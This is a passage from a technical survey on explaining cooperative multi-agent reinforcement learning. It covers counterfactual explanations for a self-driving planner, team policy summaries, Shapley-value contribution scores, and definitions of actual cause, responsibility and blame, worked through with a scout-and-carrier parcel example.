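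The car's software is a planner called IGP2, not a deep network. It predicts where other vehicles are going, simulates many sequences of manoeuvres and picks a promising one. Its reward has components with familiar names, and its manoeuvres include changing lanes and giving way. In principle, CEMA could simulate a team of trained networks in the same way, but these experiments don't show how well it would explain such a team. Someone would also have to supply meaningful features, and a single reward such as the parcel team's would leave no components to rank.

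### Does correlation across simulations show a cause?

CEMA's rankings measure associations in the simulations. A difference in means shows a treatment's effect in a randomised trial because the treatment is assigned at random, but in CEMA's simulations the planner chooses whether to change lanes based on the traffic.

Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes in half of the simulations. The car then changes lanes and arrives in 12 seconds, whereas staying behind the vehicle would have taken 15. In the other half, the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, so the car stays in its lane and arrives in 10 seconds. On average, the car takes 2 seconds longer when it changes lanes, even though every lane change saved 3 seconds. To find the effect of changing lanes, one would have to simulate the same traffic twice, forcing the car to change lanes in one run and to stay in its lane in the other, and compare the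 arrival times.

CEMA reduces this problem for goal-based explanations because it rolls back only to just before the decision, so every simulation has the same past. The other vehicles' later movements still vary, but in the lane-change scenario CEMA correctly found that changing lanes saves time, so the problem did not reverse its answer there.

The ranking of other drivers' actions is closer to an experiment because the simulation varies those actions at random. However, the simulation samples a whole route at once, so braking and turning right tend to occur together, and a regression may not separate their effects on the planner. If the simulated drivers react to the car, actions they take after its decision may also be effects of that decision.

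The parcel task shows why a justification needs more than these correlations. If we roll the failed episode back to just before the carrier's move, the carrier goes left in all 100 simulations, so there is nothing to compare. If we roll it back to before the scout's report, with the right door still open, the scout says "right" in about 90 simulations and "left" in about 10. The carrier succeeds whenever it goes right and fails whenever it goes left. The difference of −1 makes going left look like a very bad decision.

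That comparison uses the position of the open door, which the carrier didn't know. A fair test would keep the report "left" fixed, make the left door the open one in 90% of simulations, and force the carrier to go each way. Going left would then succeed 90% of the time and going right 10%, which justifies the carrier's choice.

### A language model that questions the simulator

A later method, AXIS, uses forced changes of this kind. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, let a language model investigate a decision by querying a simulator. The language model can add or remove a vehicle, make a vehicle carry out a chosen manoeuvre, or ask what a vehicle was doing at a certain time. After each simulation, it drafts an explanation and decides whether to query again, for up to ten rounds, before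 writing a final explanation.

In the lane-change scenario, the car stayed in its lane both when one language model kept the vehicle ahead from cutting in and when the model removed that vehicle. These results come from interventions, so they are better evidence of a cause than a correlation is.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models from 2024 and 2025 on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles. Another language model, Claude 3.5, rated how correct each explanation was by comparing it with an expert's. It also used the explanations to predict the car's destination and next action from four options. Without an explanation, it predicted the destination correctly 56% of the time and the next action 53% of the time. In each table cell, the first number is for explanations written without the simulator and the second is for AXIS.

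| Language model | Correctness (1 to 5) | Destination predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

AXIS improved the correctness rating for all five models. The comparison overstates these gains because Gyevnár and colleagues reported the AXIS explanation from whichever round scored best on correctness and user preference combined, whereas the explanations written without the simulator came from a single attempt. Predictions of destinations improved for four models and predictions of the next action became worse for three, but most of these changes are small compared with their standard errors of about 10 or 11 percentage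 points.

No people rated these explanations. The Claude judge sometimes marked them down for leaving out exact times and distances, details that human users might not want. The vehicles also ran planning algorithms, so these experiments do not show that AXIS can explain deep networks, and the same is true of CEMA.

The language model can draw the wrong conclusion even from sound simulations. Llama sometimes removed a vehicle unrelated to its earlier queries and then based its explanation only on that last result. A reader who sees only the final text cannot tell whether it follows from the simulations or is partly a rationalization. Including the queries and simulation results with the explanation would let the reader check.

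### Summaries and answers for whole teams

CEMA and AXIS explain one car's decision in traffic. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) explains what a whole team does and tests its method on trained neural-network policies. The method treats the team as if a single central policy chose every agent's actions from the full state.

A user lists the features that matter, such as whether a robot has detected a victim. The method then groups the states the trained team visits by their feature values and counts how often each joint action leads from one group to another. This gives a simplified map of the team's behaviour, which the method summarises by finding the most probable route from the start to the completion of all tasks. A route's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, so if a step with probability P is given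 a length of −log P, the most probable route is the shortest one and a standard shortest-path search can find it.

In one example, a drone and two ground robots had to rescue a victim, remove an obstacle and put out a fire. The map had 63 states and 577 transitions, too many for a person to take in. The summary was a short chart showing the drone and one ground robot rescuing the victim, the two ground robots removing the obstacle, and the drone fighting the fire.

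The method also answers three kinds of question:

- **When does an agent do something?** It separates the states in which the agent takes the action from the rest and finds the shortest logical rule that tells them apart.
- **Why doesn't an agent do something here?** It compares the present state with states in which the agent does act. For example, two robots don't remove an obstacle because neither has detected it.
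- **What does an agent do under certain conditions?** It reports the agent's most frequent relevant action.

A filter keeps only the agents and features relevant to the question, using facts such as how many robots a task requires. The method answered every question within seconds when it used the filter, even for a warehouse team of 19 robots, but could not answer some "when" and "why not" questions within an hour without it.

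Boggess and colleagues tested the explanations on 116 people. With the summary charts, participants answered an average of 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly, compared with 0.9 when they watched an animation of the same behaviour. With the filtered answers, they got 5.2 out of 6 questions right, compared with 2.3 for unfiltered ones.

These results show that people can use the explanations, but participants were told to base their answers on them. The study didn't test whether the networks respond to the features the explanations name. A rule that separates the states where a robot acts from those where it doesn't may pick out a feature that is often present when the robot acts but doesn't cause the action. The filter also adds facts about the task, so part of an answer may describe what the task requires rather than what the policy has learned.

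A centralised explanation fits poorly when each agent acts on its own partial view. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) therefore summarises each episode as a diagram of tasks. Each task is labelled with the agents that completed it, and an arrow runs from one task to another if some agent completed them in that order. A task that several agents complete together links their sequences. If no chain of arrows connects two tasks, the diagram does not specify their order.

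The answers to users' questions keep this uncertainty. For example, an answer might be that task A must be complete before agents 2 and 4 can do task C, and that task B may also need to be complete. The baseline method explains each agent separately and combines the results.

They tested the diagrams in four simulated tasks, with up to nine agents, and on two training algorithms, one with shared training information and one without. For a search-and-rescue team of nine, a diagram had 8 nodes and the comparison method's summary had 534, but the sizes aren't directly comparable because each diagram covers one episode and the summary covers 100. Those 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams, so no single diagram is a good guide to what the team will usually do. In the warehouse task, every condition in the answers to "when" questions was uncertain, so the user gets a long list of things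 that may matter.

The parcel team shows another limit of the method if we count reporting and delivering as tasks. The scout reports and the carrier delivers, and since no agent does both, the diagram has no arrow between the two tasks. If we used the method to explain when the carrier delivers the parcel, we would learn only that the report may need to come first, although the carrier's success depends on the report.

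In a study with 20 people, participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly when given the information from the diagrams, and 3.1 when given the comparison summaries. In another study, with 21 people, participants did significantly better on all three kinds of question when given the answers with "must" and "may".

Neither version justifies the team's behaviour. A user may learn that two robots leave an obstacle alone because they haven't detected it. This explains when the robots act, but it doesn't show that leaving the obstacle alone was a good decision. Showing that would require comparing the decision with searching for the obstacle or doing another task, using only what the robots could observe.

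### Does more trust mean better justification?

People ask for explanations partly to decide whether to rely on a system, so researchers often measure trust. An explanation that reveals good reasons for a decision should make people trust the agent more, but an increase in trust does not show that the explanation revealed good reasons.

The evidence gives little support for that inference. In the second CEMA survey, half of the participants answered nine questions about trust in self-driving cars before they saw any explanations, and the other half answered them afterwards. Trust was significantly higher in the second group, but only by about 0.11 on a five-point scale. Agreement that the cars' decisions are predictable rose most, from 3.10 to 3.33. Agreement that the cars are reliable and can be counted on to be correct at all times barely changed, from 2.30 to 2.32. Participants in the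 second group had also read human explanations, so the increase cannot be attributed to CEMA's explanations alone.

Several participants said they would prefer the car to drive more cautiously. They understood why it didn't stop but rejected the standard behind that decision, so an accurate explanation that stopping would take longer could be a reason for them to trust the car less.

Explanations can also improve understanding without increasing trust. In the 2022 study by Boggess and colleagues, people answered twice as many questions correctly with charts as with animations, but they did not rate the charts significantly higher for trust. The trust result was similar in the StarCraft study by Madumal and colleagues. But the filtered answers improved both accuracy and trust, as did the answers with "must" and "may" in the 2026 study.

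How an explanation is presented also affects trust. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people who could explore counterfactual explanations interactively reported substantially more trust than those who received static ones. Interaction may have helped them understand the system, but it could also make a rationalization more convincing. The study relied on self-reported trust and a moderate number of participants.

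Users of *CausalXRL* gave high ratings to statements that they could anticipate the agents' next moves and that the explanations matched the agents' strategies. These ratings measure the users' confidence but do not test whether either statement is true.

A better test of justification would include decisions made for bad reasons. All four of CEMA's scenarios showed decisions that the experts could explain sensibly, so the survey could not show whether bad reasons lower trust. In the parcel task, researchers could show some people the carrier that follows the report and others the carrier that always goes left. Both groups would see the same failed delivery and receive a true explanation of it. If the explanations help people judge whether a policy is justified, trust should be higher for the carrier that follows the report. If trust rises equally for both, people are responding to having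 an explanation rather than to the reasons it gives.

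## Each agent's contribution to the team's result

An agent's contribution is the difference between its team's results with and without it, usually measured over many episodes. The parcel team has a success rate of 0.9. If the scout falls silent and the carrier has to guess, the rate drops to 0.5, so the scout contributes 0.4. Without the carrier, nobody moves the parcel and the rate drops to 0, so the carrier contributes 0.9. These contributions add up to 1.3, which is more than the team's success rate, because both include the successes that require both robots.

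### The Shapley value

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's result among its members without counting anything twice. Let v(S) be the team's average return when only the agents in the group S, called a coalition, are present. In a team of n agents, agent i's Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that don't include i. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The first is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore what the agent adds, averaged over every order in which the team could assemble.

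The parcel team has two orders. The value is 0 with neither robot or only the scout, 0.5 with only the carrier, and 0.9 with both.

| Order of joining | Scout adds | Carrier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Scout, then carrier | 0 | 0.9 |
| Carrier, then scout | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Working alone, the carrier can earn 0.5 of the team's 0.9 and the scout can earn nothing. They can earn the remaining 0.4 only by working together, so the formula splits it equally between them.

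According to *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the Shapley value is the only method with all of these properties:

- **Efficiency:** the agents' values add up to the full team's result, minus whatever the result would be with no agents.
- **Symmetry:** two agents that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
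- **Null player:** an agent that never adds anything gets 0.
- **Additivity:** if the result is the sum of two scores, an agent's value for the total is the sum of its values for each score.

None of these properties concerns fault. The failed delivery began with the scout's wrong report, yet the scout's value is positive. If the scout never made a mistake, the team would always succeed, and the values would be 0.25 for the scout and 0.75 for the carrier. Half of the loss from the scout's errors is subtracted from the carrier's value, although the carrier's policy is the same in both cases. An engineer who repaired the robot with the lowest value would correctly choose the scout here, but only by luck, since even a perfect scout would have the lower value.

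### Simulating an absent agent

Most simulators can't take an agent out of the game, so researchers must decide what the "absent" agent does instead. In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) tried three substitutes: doing nothing, acting at random, and taking the actions of a randomly chosen teammate. The third makes little sense in the parcel team, where the robots have different jobs, but the first two are easy to compare. For these robots, acting at random means choosing left or right with equal probability.

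| | Absent robot does nothing | Absent robot acts at random |
|---|---|---|
| Value with nobody | 0 | 0.5 |
| Value with the scout alone | 0 | 0.5 |
| Value with the carrier alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Scout's Shapley value | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Carrier's Shapley value | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The carrier loses most of its score because a random carrier delivers half of the parcels. Both answers are right, but they compare the agent with different alternatives. *Agents that Matter* (2026) defines every score relative to a chosen intervention on the agent, which makes the alternative explicit. If the real alternative to the scout is an older model that names the open door 8 times in 10, switching to that model would lower the team's result by only 0.1.

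Exact Shapley values are also expensive. A team of n agents has 2ⁿ coalitions, which is over a million for 20 agents, and each may need many episodes. Heuillet and colleagues therefore sampled coalitions. For each sample m, they ran one episode with agent i in the coalition and one without it, and averaged the differences in team reward:

φᵢ ≈ (1/M) Σ (r₊ᵢᵐ − r₋ᵢᵐ).

One can sample coalitions with the right weights by shuffling the agents and taking those that come before agent i. Drawing M samples this way takes 2M episodes per agent, however many coalitions exist. Even so, with five agents in a simple game, 1,000 samples per agent took about ten hours on an ordinary processor. Poupart and colleagues suggest looking for methods that need less computation, such as tracing a network's output back through its layers to find which inputs mattered.

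### Shapley values in two cooperative games

Heuillet and colleagues tested their method on deep networks. In the first game, three predators chased a faster prey. The predators had identical abilities, but after training with Lowe and colleagues' algorithm, some caught the prey far more often than others. Ranking the predators by Shapley value gave the same order as ranking them by number of catches. The two rankings also matched when the researchers gave the predators speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0.

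Three predators form only eight coalitions, so the sampled values could be compared with the exact ones. The average difference was 5% in the first experiment. In the second, it was 8% for the two faster predators and 53% for the slowest, whose value was close to zero. Sampling works well here, although a team this small doesn't need it. The number of catches is also an imperfect check on these values, because a predator that drives the prey towards a teammate contributes without catching anything.

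The second game, Harvest, was a better test. Six agents collected apples, and a tree stopped growing apples once they had all been picked. Five agents had similar Shapley values, and the sixth had a value near zero. Recordings showed the sixth agent wandering without harvesting. When Heuillet and colleagues removed it from the map, the team's reward stayed at about 450 and the other agents' values hardly changed, so its Shapley value had correctly predicted the effect of removing it.

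In Harvest, the choice of substitute also mattered a lot. Values computed with idle agents differed from those computed with borrowed actions by an average of 73.1 reward units, nearly as much as an equal share of the team's reward (75). Agents that act at random or with borrowed actions can kill trees, which spoils the episode for everyone. Heuillet and colleagues concluded that doing nothing was the most faithful substitute, but it may be the worst in a game where an idle robot blocks a corridor.

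### One comparison per agent

A cheaper approach compares the full team only with versions that lack one agent. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, do this at every step of an episode. They copy the simulator, make agent i do nothing in the copy for that step, and compare the team's immediate rewards:

Importanceᵢ = (1/T) Σ (rᵗ − r₋ᵢᵗ),

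where T is the number of steps. The cost grows in proportion to the number of agents. In a test with 20 agents, computing exact Shapley values for a single step took about two hours.

In teams of four agents, the importance scores correlated strongly with Shapley values in a foraging game and a simulated warehouse. They also correlated with the agents' individual rewards, which the simulators recorded but did not give to the agents. In a version of the foraging game where three agents had fixed strengths of 1, 2 and 3, the scores ranked them correctly.

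The formula gives no credit for an action that raises the team's reward only at a later step. In the parcel task, the team receives no reward at the step when the scout reports, whether or not it sends a message, and at the next step the scout has nothing left to do. Its importance is therefore exactly 0, although silencing it for the whole episode would cut the success rate from 0.9 to 0.5. This problem may not show up in the two games, because an agent there usually earns the reward through its own final action, by picking up food or delivering a shelf.

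Comparisons of this kind are more common in training, as in the method by Foerster and colleagues. *CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, combines a similar comparison with an estimate of how one agent influences another's next action. This gives an agent credit for helping a teammate act well later, as the scout does. For teams of language models, *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compared equal sharing, approximate Shapley values and the difference made by neutralising one agent. It found neutralisation a practical compromise because it needs only one comparison per agent. Shapley values are harder to use in training because the algorithm has to learn values for many coalitions. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this makes learning unstable.

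In *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022) use each agent's learned value as the measure of its contribution, although Amato notes that such values can be arbitrary. Hu and colleagues advise against learned credit assignment when contributions differ by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Diagnosing a training algorithm

MAPPO, a popular training algorithm that limits how far each update can change a policy, usually does better than the simpler MAA2C. It did worse in the foraging game, and Mahjoub and colleagues used importance scores to investigate why. The agents' strengths were random in each episode, so over many episodes they should all have contributed about equally. Agents trained with MAA2C had more equal scores than agents trained with MAPPO. Similarly, when agents did not share network weights, a few of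 them dominated and the team earned less reward.

Khlifi, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL*, studied the same puzzle with three measures of behaviour. One is the entropy of a policy,

H(πᵢ) = −Σ πᵢ(a | o) log πᵢ(a | o),

which is high when the agent spreads its choices over many actions and 0 when it always takes the same action after a given observation. Another is how much each update changes the policy, and the third is how often the agent uses each action. With MAPPO, the policies seemed to settle too early on a poor strategy, in which one action dominated, and stayed there for over a million steps. With MAA2C, they kept changing and improving.

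The two explanations are compatible, since agents that settle too early could also end up with unequal roles. But the detailed comparisons appear to rest on one training run each. Neither group changed the suspected cause to see whether MAPPO then caught up, so unequal contributions could just as well be a result of poor learning as its cause.

In the warehouse, Khlifi and colleagues found that the successful policies relied heavily on one action that agents trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, had not learned to exploit. Earlier researchers had attributed the Q-learning agents' failure to the rarity of rewards. The finding is a useful lead, but we can't determine an agent's contribution from measures of behaviour alone. For example, the scout's policy has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A scout that named the *closed* door 9 times in 10 would have the same entropy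 and ruin the team's result.

Small samples can also create patterns by chance. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) guards against this by shuffling each agent's actions within an episode and recomputing its measures. Shuffling doesn't change how often each agent takes each action, but it destroys any coordination. A measure therefore counts as evidence of coordination only if it exceeds the shuffled result.

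### Importance at each moment

An agent's importance can change from one moment to the next. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, introduced EMAI, a method that scores every agent at every step. It trains a "masking agent" for each original agent. At each step, the masking agent either keeps its partner's action or replaces it with a random one. Training rewards the masking agents for replacing as many actions as possible while keeping the team's total reward close to normal. An agent counts as important if its actions are rarely replaced. The method needs only the original agents' observations and actions, not their networks' weights.

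Chen and colleagues tried EMAI on seven tasks: three StarCraft battles, two football scenarios and two simple movement games. The largest team had 27 agents. To test the importance scores, they randomised the action of the agent rated most important at each step, then divided the resulting change in reward by the change from randomising the action of an agent picked at random. A ratio above 1 means the method does better than chance. EMAI had the highest ratio in every task, between 11% and 118% above the other methods. In the 27-agent battle, the other methods were close to chance or below it.

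This test favours EMAI, which also randomises actions in training. Two other tests are more independent. In one, the researchers added noise to the observations of the agent each method rated most important. In the 27-agent battle, this reduced the reward by 1.41 when EMAI chose the agent and by at most 0.48 when another method did. In the other test, they replaced the chosen agent's action with one taken from a similar situation in a high-reward episode. Football counter-attacks improved by 1.44 with EMAI's choices and by at most 0.07 with the others. EMAI also led in the remaining tasks, but in two of them the improvement was smaller than its standard deviation.

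The scores can also reveal strategies that are hard to see. In the 27-agent battle against 30 enemies, EMAI marked the units on the flanks, which were spreading out to surround the enemy. In a study with 36 people, 75% thought its explanations matched human intuition better than the alternatives, and 58% thought it helped find flaws in a strategy.

EMAI would work poorly on the parcel team. Randomising the scout's report lowers the success rate to 0.5, and randomising the carrier's move as well lowers it no further. Once one robot is masked, masking the other therefore earns an extra bonus without reducing success, so EMAI would rate both robots important or neither, depending on the size of the bonus. Each masking agent also receives only the observations of the robot it masks. In the failed episode, the scout saw the right door open, as it did in many successful episodes, so EMAI would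 give it the same importance whether or not it reported correctly.

### Combining Shapley values with a causal model

*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) fits a causal model to recorded episodes, uses it to estimate what would have happened if an agent had acted at random, and computes Shapley values. It also measures how well the agents work together and turns the numbers into sentences. Combining a causal model with Shapley values is attractive because the model could remove the need to rerun the real system for every coalition.

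The tests are too simple to show whether the method works for learned teams. They cover four environments: a 5 × 5 grid, a navigation task, a predator-prey game and a set of traffic lights. Each has two or three agents, and the tests total 90 episodes of at most 20 steps each. The agents follow greedy rules with preset skill levels instead of using trained networks. Two or three agents can form only four or eight coalitions, but the method draws 12 to 15 samples, so computing the exact values would take less work. Its reported speed advantage relies on estimated running times for the other methods.

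In the grid, the more skilled agent received the higher score, 5.33 compared with 4.87. But seven of the ten agents across the four environments had negative scores, which means random actions would have served the team better. The paper is also inconsistent about the traffic lights, reporting negative scores for all three in its results but describing those scores as positive in its discussion.

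One of MACIE's measures of teamwork has a more basic problem. For each pair of agents, it takes the team's result, subtracts the result when both act at random, and then subtracts the loss from randomising each agent alone. For the parcel team, this gives 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.4, which Weinberg would interpret as interference or redundancy. In fact the robots do better than chance *only* when they work together. The usual formula for an interaction is

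v(both) − v(scout) − v(carrier) + v(nobody) = 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.4,

so MACIE's measure has the wrong sign when the individual losses are defined in this way.

### Objections to contribution scores

One objection is that dividing a joint result is a matter of convention. When an absent robot does nothing, the Shapley value splits the parcel team's joint gain of 0.4 equally. Someone could argue that the scout deserves all of it, since the carrier already delivers half the parcels alone, or that the carrier does, since the scout's report moves no parcels. The equal split follows from the Shapley value's axioms, but those axioms describe a fair way to share a payout, and it is not obvious that a diagnosis should follow the same rules. *Agents that Matter* also considers the Owen value, which takes account of predefined groups of agents, and the Myerson value, which takes account of who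 can communicate with whom. For a small team, it is more informative to report the value of every coalition and leave the joint gain undivided.

Another objection is that removing an agent puts its teammates in situations they never met in training. The calculation for the parcel team assumed that the carrier guesses when it hears nothing, but a network that has always received a report could do anything without one. If the carrier waited instead, its value alone would be 0, and both robots' Shapley values would be 0.45. Mahjoub and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with agents that do nothing, which can still get in their teammates' way.

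If scouts sometimes break down, a silent scout is realistic and the carrier's reaction to it is worth knowing. If they don't, using a realistic replacement, such as the older scout, avoids the problem. Retraining the team without a scout would measure how much the task needs one rather than how much this carrier relies on one. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* instead measures how an agent's actions affect its teammates' policies while the game runs normally.

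An agent's average contribution over many episodes cannot explain the result of a single episode. Heuillet and colleagues accept this limit because chance events make single episodes hard to compare. A structural causal model partly solves this problem by holding those events fixed. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) applies the Shapley formula within a recorded episode to effects that pass through other agents.

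Shapley values can also be computed for the failed delivery alone. The two robots together scored 0. The carrier alone would have guessed and scored 0.5 on average, and the scout alone would have scored 0. The scout's Shapley value is therefore −0.25 and the carrier's is 0.25. In a successful episode, the values are 0.25 and 0.75, so the averages over nine successes and one failure are again 0.2 and 0.7. The negative value singles out the scout, which the average hid. However, it compares the wrong report with no report rather than a correct one. If the carrier waited when it received no report, both robots would score 0 for the same failure.

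## Actual causes of a failure, responsibility and blame

Contribution scores compare a team's results with and without an agent, but after a failed delivery people usually want to know which actions caused the failure. An actual cause is an action, or a smallest set of actions, that brought about the failure in one particular episode. Investigators can use the actual causes to compute each agent's degree of responsibility and, if they also consider what the agent could have known, its degree of blame.

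### The but-for test

Courts use a simple test of causation. An action is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred but for that action. Triantafyllou and colleagues state the test for a Dec-POMDP written as a structural causal model C with noise values u. The actions A = a are a but-for cause of an outcome φ under these conditions:

1. The agents took the actions a, and φ occurred.
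2. Some alternative actions a′ would have prevented φ. In symbols, (C, u) ⊨ [A ← a′] ¬φ, which means that φ is false if we keep the noise, replace a with a′ and solve the model again.
3. No smaller part of the set A meets conditions 1 and 2.

The parcel would have arrived if either the scout's report or the carrier's move had been different, so each is a but-for cause of the failed delivery.

An action can be a but-for cause of a failure without being a mistake, and not every mistake is a cause. If the carrier ignored all reports and always went left, the scout's report would be just as wrong, but changing it would not change the outcome. The carrier's move would be the only cause.

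If chance events follow the changed action, the answer also depends on which causal model the investigator assumes. Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Gumbel-max model.

### When something else would have caused the same outcome

The but-for test gives counterintuitive results when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim is also perfect, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy had not thrown. Her throw therefore fails the but-for test, even though her rock broke the bottle.

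Halpern's solution is to hold some facts fixed while testing the cause. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition keeps conditions 1 and 3 of the but-for test and replaces condition 2 with

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ,

where M is the causal model, X is the possible cause, and W is a set of other variables held at the values w that they actually had. The facts held fixed are called the contingency. Together with the alternative x′, they form the witness, which is the evidence that X is a cause.

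Suppose the model includes a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle. His rock did not hit it, because Suzy's rock had already shattered the bottle. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock does not hit and stop Suzy from throwing, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whether or not he throws, even if we hold other facts about the actual event fixed.

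Earlier versions of the definition also let investigators set W to values it never had. In one of Halpern's examples, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots a prisoner with another gun. Under the original version, A loading the gun is a cause of the death, because whether the prisoner died would have depended on it if B had fired and C had not. The modified version avoids this result by allowing W to take only its actual values.

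The result still depends on which variables are in the model. Without a variable for whose rock hits, the model doesn't distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's, and the only cause is the two throws together. Halpern regards this as a strength, because adding a variable shows that the investigator cares about how the outcome came about. Two careful investigators diagnosing the same failure in a robot team can therefore list different causes if they choose different variables. Halpern also concedes that there is no convincing way to prove any such definition right and that one can only show it to be useful.

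### Agents that react to one another

Triantafyllou and colleagues adapted both definitions to teams and allowed only actions to serve as causes and contingencies. They then built two cases in which an agent's later action depends on an earlier one.

In one case, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and will poison it unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons the water at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. Without the first poisoning, the victim would still have died, because the assassin would have used the second chance. The but-for cause is therefore the first poisoning together with not poisoning the water again, but it seems odd to count that restraint as part of the cause of death. The Halpern-Pearl definition gives a better answer because it lets us hold the later restraint fixed, and the death then depends on the first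 poisoning alone.

In the other case, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. An assassin watches and then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Poisoning the wine is a but-for cause of the death, but the bodyguard's choice is not, because the assassin would have poisoned the water if the antidote had been in the wine.

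The Halpern-Pearl definition does worse in this case. It counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause as well, because the victim lives if we hold the poison in the wine fixed and move the antidote there. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. The assassin poisoned the wine only because the antidote was in the water.

A common fix, reviewed in Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), is to consider how normal each imagined situation is. This does not help with the bodyguard example. The victim survives only if the antidote and the poison are in the same drink, which is abnormal given what the assassin sees and wants. If that situation is excluded, the death has no cause.

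Triantafyllou and colleagues propose two properties that a good definition should have:

- **Counterfactual eligibility:** an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have been in the same information state, or memory of its past, when it acted in the witness situation.
- **Actual cause-witness minimality:** no smaller cause and contingency lie within the cause and contingency taken together.

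The but-for test violates eligibility in the case of the two chances, because the assassin's later restraint was a response to already poisoned water. The Halpern-Pearl definition violates minimality in the bodyguard's case, because its cause and contingency contain both the antidote and the poison, although the poisoning alone is a sufficient cause.

Their new definition starts with a but-for cause and the alternative actions that would have prevented the outcome. It then divides the actions according to whether the agent's information state would have been the same:

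- If Iᵢ,ₜ is unchanged, agent i's action at time t belongs to the actual cause.
- If Iᵢ,ₜ is different, the action belongs to the contingency.

When there are two chances to poison the water, the first poisoning is the cause, and not poisoning it at the second chance is the contingency. In the bodyguard's case, poisoning the wine is the only but-for cause, so the bodyguard is cleared.

| Case | But-for causes | Modified Halpern-Pearl causes | Causes under the 2022 definition |
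|---|---|---|---|
| Assassin with two chances | Early poisoning and later restraint together | Early poisoning | Early poisoning |
| Assassin who avoids the antidote | Poison in the wine | Poison in the wine; antidote in the water | Poison in the wine |
| Failed delivery | Scout's report; carrier's move | Scout's report; carrier's move | Scout's report; carrier's move |

The new definition can still give odd results. In an older puzzle that Halpern discusses, the assassin poisons the coffee only if the bodyguard has already put in an antidote. Both act, and the victim survives. Both the Halpern-Pearl definition and the 2022 definition make the antidote a cause of survival, which seems wrong because there would have been no poison without it. Removing the antidote while keeping the poison would kill the victim, neither change alone would do so, and the assassin's information state would be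 different. The poison therefore becomes the contingency and the antidote the cause. This case still requires considerations of normality.

Allowing only actions as contingencies also has a drawback. If Suzy and Billy throw at the same time without reacting to each other, the 2022 definition treats their two throws as a joint cause, because the investigator can no longer hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed.

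Trained recurrent networks raise a further difficulty because a network's information state is its whole memory, a long list of numbers that almost any change in its observations would alter slightly. If states had to match exactly, nearly every later action would become part of the contingency, and only the earliest changes would remain as causes. To avoid this, an investigator would have to decide how much two memories can differ and still count as the same state.

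### Degrees of responsibility

An action either is or isn't part of a cause, but responsibility can come in degrees. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, illustrate this with an election among 11 voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to change their votes before any one supporter's vote mattered. They define a degree of responsibility as

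1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the action. Each supporter's degree is 1 after the 6–5 vote and 1/6 after the 11–0 vote.

*Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) applies a version of this measure to plans that several agents carry out together. If a plan needs two tasks and nobody does either, the two omissions form one cause, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. With ten omitted tasks, each would have a degree of 1/10. This captures how responsibility spreads through a group, but an agent's degree falls when more of its teammates fail, so a manager who looks only for high degrees could overlook a team in which everyone performed badly.

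For a sequence of actions, Triantafyllou and colleagues define agent i's degree as the largest value of

m/k, with k = |A| + |W|,

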